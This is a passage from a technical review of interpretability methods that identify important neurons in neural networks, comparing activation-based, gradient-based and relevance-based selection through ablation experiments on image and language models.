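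$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A neuron with a mean activation of 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Selectivity was a poor guide to how far accuracy fell when neurons were ablated.

Overall accuracy can hide the damage done by removing a unit. If a test covers 1,000 equally common classes, a network that can no longer recognise one of them loses at most 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. This explains why *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found that removing one unit could reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy.

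In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne and colleagues (2022) started from linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, which tend to identify highly selective neurons as important. Ablating those neurons caused only small drops in performance, and only in some cases. The researchers then ablated groups of neurons from different regions of activation space in four image networks. The neurons that probes identified overlapped only weakly with those that ablation identified. Selectivity combined with average activity better predicted the damage from ablation.

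It makes sense that average activity helps, because the selectivity formula discards the size of the activation. A neuron with mean activations of 0.09 on dogs and 0.01 elsewhere also has a selectivity of 0.8, but if its outgoing weights are the same as the first neuron's, zeroing it changes the next layer's input by only a hundredth as much. LAPE, a method for finding language-specific neurons, similarly discards the overall firing rate.

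### Language neurons that a model can do without

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tested LAPE's neurons against neurons they had chosen by relevance. They used LLaMA2-7B and three languages: English, Chinese and Vietnamese. For each text, they used AttnLRP to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the output. They then looked for neurons whose relevance $R$ had a high kurtosis in one language and a low kurtosis in the others:

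$$\text{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's relevance across texts. Kurtosis is high when a few texts have extreme values. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98, while one with a relevance of 1 on half the texts and 0 on the other half has a kurtosis of 1. Kurtosis does not depend on the mean, so it can miss a neuron that contributes steadily to every Vietnamese text.

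Le and Li zeroed each set and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language. They did the same with LAPE's neurons and with the same number of random neurons. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Neurons zeroed | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 |
| Random | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
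| Relevance, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 |
| Random | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |
| Relevance, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 |
| Random | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| Relevance, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |

In all nine comparisons, zeroing the neurons that LAPE selected changed the score less than zeroing random ones. So the fact that a neuron fired mostly on Vietnamese text did not indicate that the model needed it to answer questions in Vietnamese. By contrast, zeroing the neurons that Le and Li chose for Vietnamese cut the Vietnamese score from 37.2 to 22.3 percent.

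To summarise such results, they devised a score called LangSpec-F1, which combines two fractions. Precision is the drop in the target language divided by the sum of that drop and the largest drop in any other language. Recall is the drop in the target language divided by the original score. For the Vietnamese set, the target drop is 14.9 points and the largest other drop is 10.6 points, in English:

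$$\text{precision} = \frac{14.9}{14.9 + 10.6} = 0.58, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{14.9}{37.2} = 0.40$$

$$\text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2 \times 0.58 \times 0.40}{0.58 + 0.40} = 0.47$$

LAPE's Vietnamese set scores 0, because the Vietnamese result rose slightly when the researchers zeroed it.

A score of 0.47 suggests more specificity than the results support. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25 percent. In Vietnamese, the intact model scored only 12.2 points above that, and zeroing the Vietnamese set removed the whole margin. It also removed about half of the margin in English and two thirds in Chinese. The English set was even less specific, since zeroing it removed 75 percent of the Vietnamese margin but only 53 percent of the English one. These sets seem to contain many neurons that the model uses in every language.

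The Chinese set failed the test. Zeroing it lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points, less than the 3.1 points lost by zeroing random neurons, and lowered the Vietnamese score by 3.8. Le and Li also don't report how much the scores varied across random draws, so it is hard to know how much of any small difference is due to chance.

The best evidence for their method comes from a different model. Zeroing the same Vietnamese neurons in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a version of the model further trained for conversation, without selecting them again, lowered the Vietnamese score by 12.0 points but the English and Chinese scores by only 2.9 and 2.2. Some of the neurons selected by relevance therefore matter more for Vietnamese than for the other two languages, even if they looked less specific in the original test.

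### Neurons with nearly closed gates

Activations may still carry useful information about language, even though LAPE failed in LLaMA2-7B. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* also selects neurons by their activations but uses the full range of values. For each neuron, it measures how much the distributions of the gate's output overlap between seven languages. Overlap ranges from 0, when two distributions share no values, to 1, when they are identical. The method selects neurons whose distributions for one language, or a small group of languages, overlap little with those for the rest.

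Suppose a neuron's gate output is always close to 3 in French and close to 1 in the other languages. It is positive on every token in every language, so LAPE can't select it. The newer method does select it, because its values in French barely overlap with its values in the other languages.

The researchers tested neurons by replacing their gate outputs with the average over the other languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the neurons LAPE selected did cause selective damage this time. Accuracy on a reading test fell by an average of 2.75 points in the target language and only 0.07 points in the others. Replacing the newer method's neurons lowered accuracy by 4.94 points in the target language, with no average loss in the others, even though that method selected fewer neurons (2,972, compared with 4,587 for LAPE).

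English was the main exception to LAPE's success. LAPE assigned 61 neurons to English, and replacing their values did no measurable damage. Replacing the values of the English neurons found by the newer method raised the model's loss on English Wikipedia by 1.47. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. Between 63 and 72 percent of the newer method's English neurons had a negative average gate output on English text, so any score that counts only positive values as firing misses them.

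The Swish function never goes below about −0.28, so a negative average means that the gate is nearly closed. If such a neuron is active in other languages, replacing its value with its average in those languages switches it on during English text. Some of the damage may then come from a false signal that the text is in another language, which would mean that the model's performance on English depends on these neurons staying inactive.

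A steering experiment fits that interpretation. The researchers tried to make the model continue English text in another language by setting English neurons to their average activation in other languages and the target language's neurons to their average in that language. The output was in the intended language 75 percent of the time when they used the English neurons with negative averages, 15 percent with the positive-average neurons, and 1 percent with LAPE's neurons. However, steering the model into English worked almost every time with the positive-average neurons and with LAPE's neurons.

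To check whether the damage came from moving activations a long way, they also chose random neurons in the same layers and moved each by as many standard deviations as its selected counterpart. The average loss in the target language rose by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

All these results concern the gate's output alone. The full activation, which also includes the input term, is positive about half the time in every language, so its firing rate does little to distinguish languages. Selecting neurons by full activation lowered the ratio of damage in target languages to damage in other languages from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE and from 274 to 194 for the newer method.

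### Silencing the weakest activations

The strongest recent evidence that activation shows a neuron matters concerns the activation's size on a single token. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many small blocks, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. Ablating the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent.

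They conclude that neurons exert most of their influence at the extremes of their range, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also supports this. It compares the most active neurons in an MLP block with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate the block using a small number of learned features at a time. Keeping only the most active neurons reproduced the block's output less accurately than transcoders did, but preserved the model's predictions better.

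Part of this result follows from arithmetic. A neuron with a nearly zero activation adds little to the residual stream unless its output vector is very long, so zeroing it on that token should do little damage. A large activation is a less reliable sign that a neuron matters, since $A$ in the five-neuron example fired most strongly and had no effect on M.

The arithmetic also uses zero as the baseline. A neuron's inactivity on one of two prompts can help explain why a model treats them differently, but the Goodfire procedure would set the neuron to zero on that prompt, which would change nothing because it is already inactive.

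### Neurons that fire alike in different models

Researchers can also use activations to identify important neurons by comparing several models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call Rosetta Neurons, which have similar activations in independently trained networks. They ran two language models on the same set of about 10 million tokens and computed the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each has its highest correlation with the other. They found few matches between untrained models, or between trained models when they shuffled the tokens for one of them.

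Matching neurons between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 identified 2,672 of Pythia's 36,864 neurons (7 percent). Zeroing them damaged Pythia's predictions of ordinary text far more than zeroing the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers, drawn at random five times. The matching used only activations, not gradients or ablation, so the activations did carry information about which neurons matter.

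The ablation covered one small model and measured perplexity on a wide mixture of text. It shows that the group as a whole matters for general language modelling, but not that the group explains a particular answer. The control neurons were matched by layer but not by how strongly they usually fire, so some of the rise in perplexity could come from removing larger constant contributions.

Dravid and colleagues also found that larger models have more of these shared neurons, but that these make up a smaller fraction of the total. The number of shared neurons grows roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones.

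In a separate experiment, the researchers used one shared neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in six programming languages. The neuron achieved an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. An unshared neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09. The shared neuron's accuracy makes it easy to say when it fires, but the experiment didn't test whether Pythia needs it to write JavaScript.

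### A smaller share but a larger number

Goodfire's figure of 92.2 percent comes from one model, whose design affects the result. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The title is a reply to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay in which Cammarata, one of the Goodfire researchers, argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in large models directly.

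inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold.

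| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons kept in Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8 percent) in the experts that the router chose, and left intact another expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculates that, with this shared expert included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. When all the active neurons are ranked together, only 12 percent are needed.

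Neurons may also look more selective in an expert than they would in a dense model. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models, and that the difference grows as the router uses a smaller share of the experts. This could be because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

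The two sets of results are compatible. Most activations on a given token can be silenced with little increase in average loss, especially in large models, but the remaining neurons are still far too many for anyone to read through.

### From total loss to one prediction

A small rise in average loss can hide large changes to individual predictions. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2 over 1,000 tokens. A rise of 2.9 percent adds an average of 0.058 per token, or 58 in total. If the rise is spread evenly, the probability of each correct token falls by about 6 percent, which hardly matters. If it is split equally among only ten tokens, the loss on each rises by 5.8, which divides its probability by about 330. Someone trying to explain one of those ten predictions would find that the strongest neurons don't reproduce it.

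Even when a model makes the same prediction with only its strongest neurons, those neurons are only jointly sufficient for it, and many of them may be supporting grammar, formatting or other possible words. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement because their metric compared just two verb forms. Loss depends on the probability of the correct token relative to every alternative, so preserving it for all kinds of text requires many neurons that have no effect on a comparison between two verb forms.

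Researchers who work with learned features instead of neurons have the same problem. A post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, points out that two features can both be active on a prompt but feed entirely different later features, so that only one affects the output. To help tell such features apart, the researchers look at what each one connects to downstream and give more weight to connections between features that are often active together.

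### Descriptions based on what makes a neuron fire

People often use activations to describe a neuron as well as to select it. They collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and summarise what these have in common. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested how much of a neuron's effect such descriptions capture.

One study ablated every filter in ResNet-50, an image network, one at a time and measured the effect on 50,000 photographs. The 100 photographs (0.2 percent) that activated a filter most strongly accounted for only 1.5 percent of its effect on average, and the top 10 percent accounted for 31 percent. Ablating a filter therefore affects the network's response to these photographs more than to average ones, but a description based only on them leaves out most of what the filter does. One filter responded most strongly to snow and skiing,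 but at lower activations it responded to dogs and similar animals.

To score a description, they used another model to predict the filter's activation from the description alone. They then put the predicted activation into the network and measured how far the loss moved from its original value:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \left|L(x;\, a_j \leftarrow \text{predicted}) - L(x)\right|}{\sum_x \left|L(x;\, a_j \leftarrow \text{mean}) - L(x)\right|}$$

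Here $L(x)$ is the loss of the intact network on photograph $x$. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. If using the mean changes the loss by 0.100 on average and using the predicted activations changes it by 0.098, the description scores 0.02.

The three earlier methods that Oikarinen and Weng tested did about as badly, with average scores between 0.014 and 0.022. Their method describes a filter as a weighted sum of several concepts, such as 2.8 times "snowmobile" plus 2.6 times "ski", and fits the weights to the filter's full range of activations. It scored 0.073, more than three times the best earlier score but still close to zero.

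The Goodfire results are much better, though they measure something narrower. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish text on which the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers replaced activations in the high range with ones simulated from the description, they reversed 73 percent of the reversible damage from ablating the neuron.

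The 2 percent and 73 percent scores come from different tests on different models, so they don't show that descriptions improved by that much in two years. Oikarinen and Weng scored every photograph in their test set, including the many on which a filter was only weakly active, while the 73 percent covers only strong activations. One score also divides by all the damage from using the mean, and the other by only the part that can be restored. The effect of a neuron in ResNet-50 was spread over many inputs, whereas Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in their language model had most of their effect when they fired strongly. A description of strong activations would therefore capture more of the effect in the language model even if the method had not improved.

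Simulation connects a description to the model's behaviour, unlike matching the description to a few top examples. But it tests only whether the description captures when and how strongly the neuron fires, so a description could pass without mentioning how the neuron affects the prediction.

### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that researchers should look at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. Judged by its inputs, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems to respond to unrelated subjects, but it promotes "John" both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

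The neuron also shows why the sign matters. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the model subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. Its direct effect on a choice between two words is approximately

$$a_j\; w_{\text{out},j} \cdot (u_{\text{answer}} - u_{\text{rival}})$$

where $u$ is the vector that the model uses to compute a word's logit, and the final normalisation is treated as a constant. Suppose the activation is −2 and the product of the two vectors is −1.5. The output vector favours the rival word, but the neuron adds 3 to M.

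The formula measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. A neuron in an early layer may act mostly by activating later neurons, so its effect on M may not be clear from its output vector. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

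*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, since a neuron always adds some multiple of the same fixed vector. The paper selects neurons by both what makes them fire and what they add. Adding these neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

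Being able to read a neuron's output doesn't make that neuron necessary. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, even though most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to that fact.

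## Selection methods compared under the same removal test

Removing LAPE's neurons had less effect than removing random ones in one model and caused selective damage in another, but the two experiments used different replacement values and tests. A fairer way to compare selection methods is to run several on the same network and use the same removal procedure for the neurons each one selects. Three studies have done this, one in 2018 and two in 2026.

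### Filters removed one at a time

When Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced conductance in 2018, they compared it with three other scores on Inception, an image network. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they took each method's ten highest-scoring filters, ablated them one at a time, and recorded how far the network's score for its top label fell. They then calculated the correlation between each method's scores and the drops. They ran a similar test, using 100 sentences, on a smaller network that classifies reviews as positive or negative.

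| Score | Correlation with ablation, photographs | Correlation with ablation, reviews | Accuracy of a classifier using five selected filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 | 48.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% |
| Activation times gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% |

A filter's activation strength was almost useless for predicting the effect of removing it. For reviews, internal influence, which leaves out the change in activation, even had the wrong sign on average.

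Activation times gradient came first in both ablation tests, but Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test favours it by construction. Ablating one filter and measuring the drop is like taking a gradient in one large step. If $a$ is the filter's activation and the rest of the network stays as it is, the drop is

$$M(a) - M(0) = a\,M'(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 M''(a) + \dots$$

The first term is activation times gradient. The other terms are zero if M is linear in the activation. In the review network, only one small layer separates the pooled filters from the output score, so M is probably almost linear. This would explain the correlation of 0.99.

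The test can even give a score a lower result for correctly crediting neurons that matter. In the five-neuron example, where either $C$ or $D$ can supply the same 2 points of M, ablating $A$ to $E$ one at a time lowers M by 0, 3, 0, 0 and −2. Activation times gradient gives exactly these numbers, so its correlation with them is 1. Integrated gradients gives 0, 3, 1, 1 and −2, a correlation of 0.95. Its correlation is lower because it credits $C$ and $D$, but that credit is correct because ablating both together lowers M by 2.

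The last column of the table comes from a test without ablation. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose sets of five labels, such as five kinds of boat, and used each score to select filters that seemed important for those labels. They then trained a simple classifier on the selected filters alone. Guessing would give 20 percent accuracy. Conductance gave the highest accuracy with both five and twenty filters. With twenty, it reached 87.8 percent, compared with 84.4 percent for activation times gradient. This test measures how much information the filters carry about the label, which the original network may not use.

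They also removed filters cumulatively, in order of conductance, until the network changed its prediction. This took 3.7 filters on average, ten or fewer for 97 of the 100 photographs, and never more than 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed only five predictions. These results show better than the correlations do that conductance finds filters the prediction depends on, because they come from removing groups of filters and checking whether the prediction changes. However, the paper gives no such count for activation times gradient, activation alone or random filters.

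The study therefore gives good reason to distrust activation and internal influence as estimates of a filter's effect, at least in these two networks. It doesn't establish whether conductance or activation times gradient is better. The correlations also cover only each method's top ten filters, so a method isn't penalized for missing an important one.

### Seven selectors on five language models

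Eswar and colleagues published a much larger comparison in July 2026, in which they removed rows of weight matrices instead of neurons. Two thirds of the 1,376,256 rows in Llama-3.1-8B hold the gate weights or input weights of an MLP neuron, and zeroing either row silences that neuron. Each remaining row produces one coordinate of an attention vector or of an MLP block's output.

They tested seven selectors:

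- random scores;
- magnitude, the average size of the weights in a row;
- Wanda, a pruning method that multiplies each weight by the typical size of the input it receives;
- mean activation, here the average size of the row's output;
- relevance propagation, in the AttnLRP version;
- integrated gradients, with 16 steps from a zero baseline;
- a consensus that averages the ranks from relevance propagation and integrated gradients.

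Each selector used 128 short passages from Wikipedia, except random scores and magnitude, which need no data. Each ranked all the rows of the model in one list. The researchers zeroed the 30 percent ranked least important and measured perplexity on other passages. In a separate run, they zeroed the 30 percent ranked most important. A good selector should give a low perplexity in the first run and a high one in the second. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, whose perplexity is 10.6 when intact.

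| Selector | Least important rows removed | Most important rows removed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 | 0.8 |
| Magnitude | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 976,135 | 1.9 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 | 2.7 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 | 7 |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8,320,000 | 8,320,000 | 10,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 | 1,400,000 | 14,000 |
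| Consensus | 66 | 1,540,000 | 1,540,000 | 23,000 |

A perplexity of 10.6 means the model predicts as well as if it were guessing among 10.6 equally likely tokens. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so random guessing would give a perplexity of about 128,000. Removing the rows ranked least important by mean activation made the model slightly worse than random guessing.

The validity gap does not reveal this failure, because nearly all of the gap comes from the run that removes the most important rows. Mean activation's gap of 790,875 is more than half that of integrated gradients. Integrated gradients left a perplexity of 98 in the other run, but even a perplexity of 10,000 there would have shrunk its gap by less than 1 percent.

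The ratio of the two perplexities separates the methods better, at about 7 for mean activation and 14,000 for integrated gradients. It is also the more natural comparison, because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a ratio of perplexities corresponds to a difference in loss, here 1.9 for mean activation and 9.6 for integrated gradients. Ratios can still mislead when both removals ruin the model, so the perplexity after removing the least important rows is the figure to look at first. In Qwen3-8B, mean activation has a ratio of about 4,700, although removing the rows it ranked least important raised perplexity from 18.6 to about 66,000. Removing those ranked least important by integrated gradients raised it only to 229.

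### What the audit does and doesn't show about activation

Mean activation failed to find rows that could be removed safely, but it was much better at finding essential ones. Removing only the top 5 percent of rows in Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity to 715,000 when the rows were ranked by mean activation, 653,000 by integrated gradients and 611,000 by relevance propagation. Removing a random 5 percent gave far lower but widely varying perplexities, 101 in the matching run and 5,647 in another. Many of the rows with the strongest outputs are therefore essential, like the five neurons whose removal broke LLaVA, but so are many rows with weak outputs. Since 5 percent of the rows is nearly 69,000, the result is weak evidence about the small sets that people offer as explanations.

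Part of the failure may come from ranking every row in one list. Typical output sizes differ between layers, so ranking by mean activation could empty the layers where outputs are small. Random controls show how much the distribution of removals across layers can matter. When Eswar and colleagues removed random rows but matched integrated gradients' count in each layer, perplexity was 1,301. It was 762,286 when they drew random rows evenly from the whole model, and 98 when they used the rows integrated gradients had chosen. Measured in loss, about 70 percent of integrated gradients' advantage over random removal came from sparing the right layers.

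For relevance propagation, the choice of rows within layers didn't help. Random rows, matched to the number it selected in each layer, gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 from its own rows. The same happened in Qwen3-8B (649 against 724). Ranking by mean activation separately within each layer would be a fairer test of whether activation identifies the right rows.

Mean activation also did best in one case. Removing the 10 percent of rows with the weakest outputs from Gemma-3-12B left its perplexity at 19.0, the same as when intact, while removing the rows chosen by integrated gradients raised it to 57. At 20 percent, integrated gradients did far better, with a perplexity of 71 compared with more than 10 trillion for mean activation. Mean activation's result at 10 percent may be an accident of the model's design. Gemma 3 has an image encoder that text never activates, and the audit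 lists more weight matrices for this model than its text blocks account for. If the list included the encoder's rows, mean activation would have removed them first, without changing the perplexity.

Even the better selectors did not leave a usable model when 30 percent of the rows were removed. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight standard tests fell from 67.1 percent to 38.3 with integrated gradients and 39.2 with the consensus, not far above the 31.6 for random removal. The methods differed more clearly when only 10 percent of the rows were removed, with accuracy at 58.4 percent for integrated gradients and 27.7 for mean activation. Relevance propagation's accuracy was 32.5 percent, about the same as random removal's, although its perplexity was far lower (219 versus 40,100). Relevance propagation also has the largest gap of all the methods, so an engineer who chose by the gap would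 have picked it.

Removing the least important 30 percent of rows by consensus gave the lowest perplexity in four of the five models and came close behind integrated gradients in the fifth. Removing only the rows that both methods put in their bottom 30 percent appeared to work even better, leaving Llama-3.1-8B with a perplexity of 10.7. But this overlap is smaller than either method's list, so some of the improvement may come from removing fewer rows.

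### Stable rankings that are wrong

A check that takes less compute than ablation is to repeat the ranking on other text and see whether it changes. Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B using 8 passages and then 128, and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.994 for mean activation and 0.9998 for Wanda, the two selectors in this check whose "unimportant" rows did the most damage when removed. It was 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for relevance propagation. The ranking by mean activation also hardly changed when the text was switched from Wikipedia to general web text (correlation 0.993).

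A row with large weights or large inputs tends to have a large output on almost any text, so its average output settles after a few passages, whether or not it matters to the prediction. A stable ranking therefore doesn't necessarily identify the important rows. Ranking rows by their order in the model file, for example, would give a stability of exactly 1. Mean activation and integrated gradients rank the rows in somewhat opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.44.

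More data didn't improve Wanda's ranking. As the number of passages grew from 8 to 128, perplexity after removing the rows Wanda ranked least important rose from 197,000 to 360,000. With integrated gradients, perplexity fell from 123 to 98.

Eswar and colleagues conclude that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid ranking. They clearly show that it isn't sufficient, but their evidence on necessity is weaker, because even their least stable selector had a correlation above 0.9. A ranking that changes almost completely between samples can't be right both times. Mishra found, for example, that the single-neuron ranking correlated at only 0.06 between halves of the data. A stability check can therefore give reason to reject some rankings, but those that pass still need to be tested.

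The other half of the audit concerned rows whose removal makes a chat model refuse harmful requests. The top 1 percent of rows chosen by relevance propagation and by integrated gradients overlapped by only 3 to 6 percent, yet zeroing rows chosen by either method made Llama-3.1-8B refuse more than 80 percent of requests involving hate or crime.

### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

The audit measured how well a model predicts text in general. Arora and colleagues (from the research lab Transluce, ICML 2026) tested only subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. Some sentence openings were as short as "The parents", while others put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

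With mean ablation, the 200 or so neurons that RelP ranked highest had nearly perfect keep-only and removal scores. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to reach the same scores. The RelP figure counts a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

The choice of where to measure mattered more than the choice between the two scores. With integrated gradients used for both, sets of neurons and sets taken from the MLP block's output differed in size by a factor of a hundred. The down-projection, which lies between the two, converts a layer's 14,336 activations into 4,096 coordinates, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons.

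For example, suppose one neuron encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and its output vector has nonzero entries in all 4,096 coordinates. Before the down-projection, a researcher can keep the signal by keeping one activation. After it, the researcher must keep all 4,096 coordinates to preserve the signal intact, along with everything other neurons have added to them. Arora and colleagues suggest a related reason, which is that each neuron applies its own nonlinear function. This encourages training to align meaningful distinctions with individual neurons, whereas nothing similar favours the coordinates of the block's output.

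Neurons looked like a poor basis for explanations in earlier studies that measured after the down-projection, so researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained networks that represent a model's activations as many rarely active features. On subject-verb agreement, neurons ranked by RelP did about as well as these features, without the errors sparse autoencoders introduce by approximating the original activations.

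Measuring before the down-projection had a similar advantage in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama, the advantage also held when the researchers gave the selector only the original sentences, without counterfactuals. RelP still needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients, whether the test replaced neurons with means or with zeros.

RelP's lead over other gradient methods is less general. The paper also tested it on the MIB benchmark, where the components are whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and the selector ranks the connections between them. The benchmark score is the average distance of the keep-only score from 1, so lower is better. RelP and ordinary activation times gradient both averaged 0.08 over five tasks, compared with 0.74 for random rankings. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also reports similar removal results for neurons chosen by RelP and by a version of integrated gradients. On the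 agreement task in Pythia-1B, these two methods largely chose the same neurons. According to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, all 18 neurons in the final set were among the top 35 on both lists.

The comparison of RelP with integrated gradients leaves out activation-based selectors, so it can't show how much using gradients helps. Shilov and colleagues provide some of that evidence. Their groups of neurons passed the ablation tests for at least one layer on 2.7 percent of prompts when based on activation alone, 6.3 percent when based on the gradient alone, and 9.9 percent when based on the product of the two. Activation alone was therefore of some use here, but much less than activation combined with the gradient.

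### When the score approximates the test

Most of the methods that win these comparisons estimate the effect of ablation, as *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* notes of activation times gradient. The removal test can therefore seem circular, as if it checked only whether one calculation approximates another.

The objection is largely right for filters removed one at a time, but weaker for the other two studies. An estimate can be wrong, as activation times gradient is for a saturated neuron, and comparing it with real ablations can reveal the error. Saying that a prediction depends on certain neurons also implies something about what would happen without them. Removing them is a reasonable test of that claim, even if they were selected by activation, which doesn't predict the result of removal. The test is irrelevant only if the claim is just that the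 neurons fire.

Removing a whole set tests the neurons' combined effect, whereas most scores treat neurons singly or assume that their effects add up. In Mishra's experiment, the sum of the single effects usually had the opposite sign to the effect of the group. A ranking that produces good sets captures something that single ablations would not have revealed.

A subtler bias comes from matching a method's baseline to the test's replacement value. Eswar and colleagues computed integrated gradients from a baseline of zero and then tested the ranking by setting rows to zero, which probably improved the method's result. Transluce's main experiment avoided an exact match by using counterfactual baselines for the scores and means for the test. The match can affect which method ranks first. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora and colleagues found that the order of the methods changed when they replaced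 components with zeros instead of counterfactual values.

That paper also trains a selector on the removal test itself, which is the extreme case of the circularity. Each component has an adjustable score that starts at zero. At each training step, the method draws a random set size $k$ and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. It uses these weights to mix each component's own value with its counterfactual value, runs the model, and adjusts the scores to increase M. After thousands of steps, the scores give a ranking that should work at every set size.

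The first training step makes an adjustment equivalent to activation times gradient, apart from a constant shift, with the gradient taken in the partly ablated model. Averaging this step over the random set sizes gives a version of integrated gradients. Both familiar scores can therefore be seen as the result of training on the removal test and stopping after one step.

With longer training, the method scored 5.6 on MIB's secret test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is the plain area under the keep-only curve, which increases with overshoot. A ranking that reproduced the intact model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the selected parts often favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does, as $\{B, C, D\}$ did in the five-neuron example.

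Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and add a second measure, which counts how often the right answer still scores higher than its rival and gives extra weight to small sets. On that measure, their method was either ahead of integrated gradients or close behind it, depending on the type of component. Its large lead on the benchmark therefore comes mostly from overshoot and is weak evidence of how closely the selected parts match what the model did.

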